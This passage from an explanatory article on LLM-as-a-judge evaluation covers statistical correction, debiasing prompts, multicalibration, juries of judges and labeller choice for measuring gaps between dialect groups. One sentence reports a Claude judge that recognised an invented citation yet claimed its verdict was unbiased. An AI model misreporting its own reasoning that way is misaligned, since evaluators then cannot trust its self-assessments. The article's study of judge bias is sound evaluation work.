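> [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

In this formula, p is the measured rate from n verdicts by the judge, and t is the corrected rate. The sample contains m₁ requests that people labelled as understood and m₀ that they labelled as misunderstood. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term, since the other two depend on the human labels. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which widens the margin of error. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.01, so the margin of error is ten times as wide as it would be without the division.

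Suppose the judge labels 1,000 requests from each group in the false-gap case, and people label another 100 from each. If the sample matches the true error rates exactly, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues, with its small-sample adjustment, is 71% to 88% for group A and 67% to 92% for group B. The estimated gap between the groups is then zero, plus or minus about 15 points.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
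|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 8 points | ±4 points |
| Correction with each group's error rates | 0 points | ±15 points |
| The 100 human labels per group alone | 0 points | ±11 points |
| Judge's verdicts adjusted for each group's net error | 0 points | ±10 points |

The raw verdicts give the narrowest interval, 4 to 12 points, but it excludes the true gap of zero. The correction removes the bias, but its interval is wide enough to include a gap of 10 points in either direction. Narrowing its margin of error to 5 points would take nearly 700 human labels per group, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

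In this example, the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data. They compared seven judges' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with human votes, and for every judge, human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than the correction did. The strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to the point where the correction would give the less variable estimate. By their formula, when the true rate is 80%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.89 each to reach that point. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on an easier benchmark, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

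The last row of the table uses a simpler adjustment called the difference estimator. It subtracts the judge's net error in the labelled sample, which Crayton uses to explain false gaps. In group B, the judge wrongly rejects 12% of requests and wrongly accepts 4%, so the estimate is 72% + 12% − 4%, or 80%.

This adjustment is slightly more precise here than human labels alone, but it works only if people label a random sample of each group's requests. If an evaluator instead chose 50 understood and 50 misunderstood requests from group B, the judge would, on average, wrongly reject 7.5 of the understood requests and wrongly accept 10 of the misunderstood ones. The adjustment would then turn 72% into 69.5%. The formula from Lee and colleagues would still give 80%, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of understood requests in the labelled sample.

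### Changing the prompt or the procedure

Many proposed fixes need few or no human labels because they try to make the judge itself less biased. Most of them reduce a judge's average error, which may have little effect on a gap between groups:

| Method | Error it targets | Effect on a gap caused by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Order swapping | Position bias in pairwise judging | Helps only if one group's answers tend to come first |
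| Length control | Reaction to length | Helps if the extra length is padding, but may remove a real gap |
| Bias-aware prompts and self-debiasing | Reaction to a style cue | May help if the groups' answers differ in that cue |
| Jury of judges | Chance variation between verdicts | Doesn't help if the judges share a bias |
| Multicalibration | Wrong confidence within particular groups | Can correct the gap, given enough labels from each group |

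A judge's average error can fall while a bias remains. When Soumik combined order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for formatted answers also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that the judge always prefers formatting. This judge could still favour a user group whose answers had more headings and lists. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the preference to 0.49. No method in the study reduced every judge's reaction to length.

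Like order swapping alone, the combined method can turn correct verdicts into ties. On a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Length control estimates how length affects a judge's scores, then predicts the scores it would give answers of equal length. The estimate can be wrong if the system's misunderstandings also affect the length of its answers. In the earlier hidden-gap example, the judge's reward for extra length cancelled out its penalty for misunderstanding. If this happened in every answer, the scores wouldn't vary with length, so a statistical analysis would find no length bias and the gap would stay hidden. A crossed test avoids this problem because the evaluator changes the length while keeping the content fixed. It would show that the judge adds half a point per 100 words, and subtracting that bonus from the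 scores would reveal the gap.

Yin and colleagues tested two ways of having a judge correct itself. A bias-aware prompt warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides. In self-debiasing, the judge decides first, then examines its verdict for signs of the bias and decides again. They tested both on seven biases, with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 percentage points.

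According to the paper's published figures, warnings helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and did slight harm in seven. These results are more mixed than its description of "consistent improvements" suggests. Warnings about formatting lowered the accuracy of all three judges.

The two methods also had different strengths. A warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 initial mistakes on the citation questions, while self-debiasing corrected only 28. When reviewing its verdict, Claude often identified the citation as invented but still answered that it had not been biased.

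An evaluator who doesn't know which bias to name can ask the judge to look for "any systematic bias". For position and emotional tone, this worked about as well with Claude as naming the bias. For length, it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming the bias raised it to 98.6%. All these tests used pairs of answers and didn't compare user groups. Neither method teaches a judge a dialect it can't read, so neither is likely to fix a gap caused by misreading.

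### Multicalibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it assigns a 70% chance that people would prefer an answer, they should prefer such answers about 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but overconfident for one group and underconfident for another. Multicalibration adjusts the judge's confidence so that it is calibrated within many groups at once. It is one of the few methods aimed directly at errors that differ between groups.

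*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to pairwise judging. Its method, CallM, uses human-labelled pairs to learn where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, then corrects the confidence for new pairs. The groups in its experiments were pairs of answers sorted by order, length or model family. Across five datasets, CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The other methods, which included order swapping and length control, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM also raised the judge's accuracy, from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset.

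CallM can find some biases that nobody has named, because it works from a numerical representation of the answers' text. Specifying which groups to protect lowered the remaining error for length by another 32% on average. CallM's standard representation covers only the two answers, so it might not pick up the dialect of the request. An evaluator comparing dialects should therefore label each pair with the user's dialect.

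The method needs a lot of labels. The remaining error for position was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which has about 74,000 pairs, and 13.4% on the smallest, which has 709, though the datasets also differ in other ways. According to the paper, the guarantees weaken for rare groups, and the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. Speakers of African American English could easily fall into either category. The paper leaves pointwise scoring, which most comparisons of user groups rely on, for future work.

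### Juries of judges

A majority vote of several LLM judges cancels out their mistakes well only if the judges make different ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how strongly errors were correlated across several verdicts from the same judge on each item. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

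The standard formula for averaging correlated votes shows how little extra votes add:

> equivalent independent votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × correlation)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and with a correlation of 0.7, to about 1.3. The audit's results fit this, since the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and only 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

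Even a jury that greatly improved accuracy might leave a gap between user groups unchanged. If every judge misreads the habitual "be", the majority vote will be wrong too. A jury could help if some of its members read the dialect well, but the evaluator would have to find out which ones do, and it may then be simpler to use the best one alone.

### Whose labels count as truth

Correction and multicalibration both use human labels as the ground truth. If the labellers misread a dialect in the same way as the judge, the correction will not remove the error.

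Suppose a system understands 80 of 100 requests from speakers of African American English. Ten of those 80 contain the habitual "be", which both the judge and the labellers misread, so they mark the system's answers as misunderstandings. Both report a rate of 70%. Because the judge agrees with the labellers, its estimated sensitivity and specificity are perfect, and the corrected rate stays at 70%. If the true rate for Standard English speakers is also 80%, and the judge and labellers mark the answers to their requests correctly, the evaluator will report a false gap of 10 points and describe it as checked against human judgement.

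Judges' ratings also match those of some groups of people more closely than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 human annotators on ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Models trained to follow instructions were on average 0.047 closer to White annotators than to Black annotators, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions of ratings. They were also closer to annotators with a college degree than to those with a high-school education. An evaluator who checked such a judge mainly against White, college-educated annotators would probably overestimate how well it agrees with everyone else.

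Asking a judge to answer as a member of another group doesn't solve this. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-following models to rate texts as a Black annotator would, the models' ratings became less similar to those of Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 points more offensive than the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080 points, about 50% more than that difference. Labels from an LLM told to judge as a dialect speaker are therefore a doubtful substitute for labels from actual speakers.

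The study covered matters of taste in English, with about six ratings per text, so it doesn't show whose reading of a request a judge reproduces. Intent also differs from offensiveness, because two groups can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without either being wrong. The tenant who wrote "I be paying my rent a few days late" knows what she meant, so a labeller who thinks she is late only this month is mistaken.

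The best reference is therefore the writer's own account of what they meant, collected before the system answers. If the writer isn't available, other speakers of the dialect are the next best choice. Once the intent is settled, labellers from any background can help decide whether an answer addresses it, though they may still disagree about borderline cases. The correction from Lee and colleagues assumes that labellers don't disagree or that a fixed rule resolves their disagreements. To check how much this matters, an evaluator can have labellers from both groups label the same answers, then calculate the gap separately from each group's labels. If the two gaps differ noticeably, the size of the gap depends on who labelled the answers, and the evaluator should report both.
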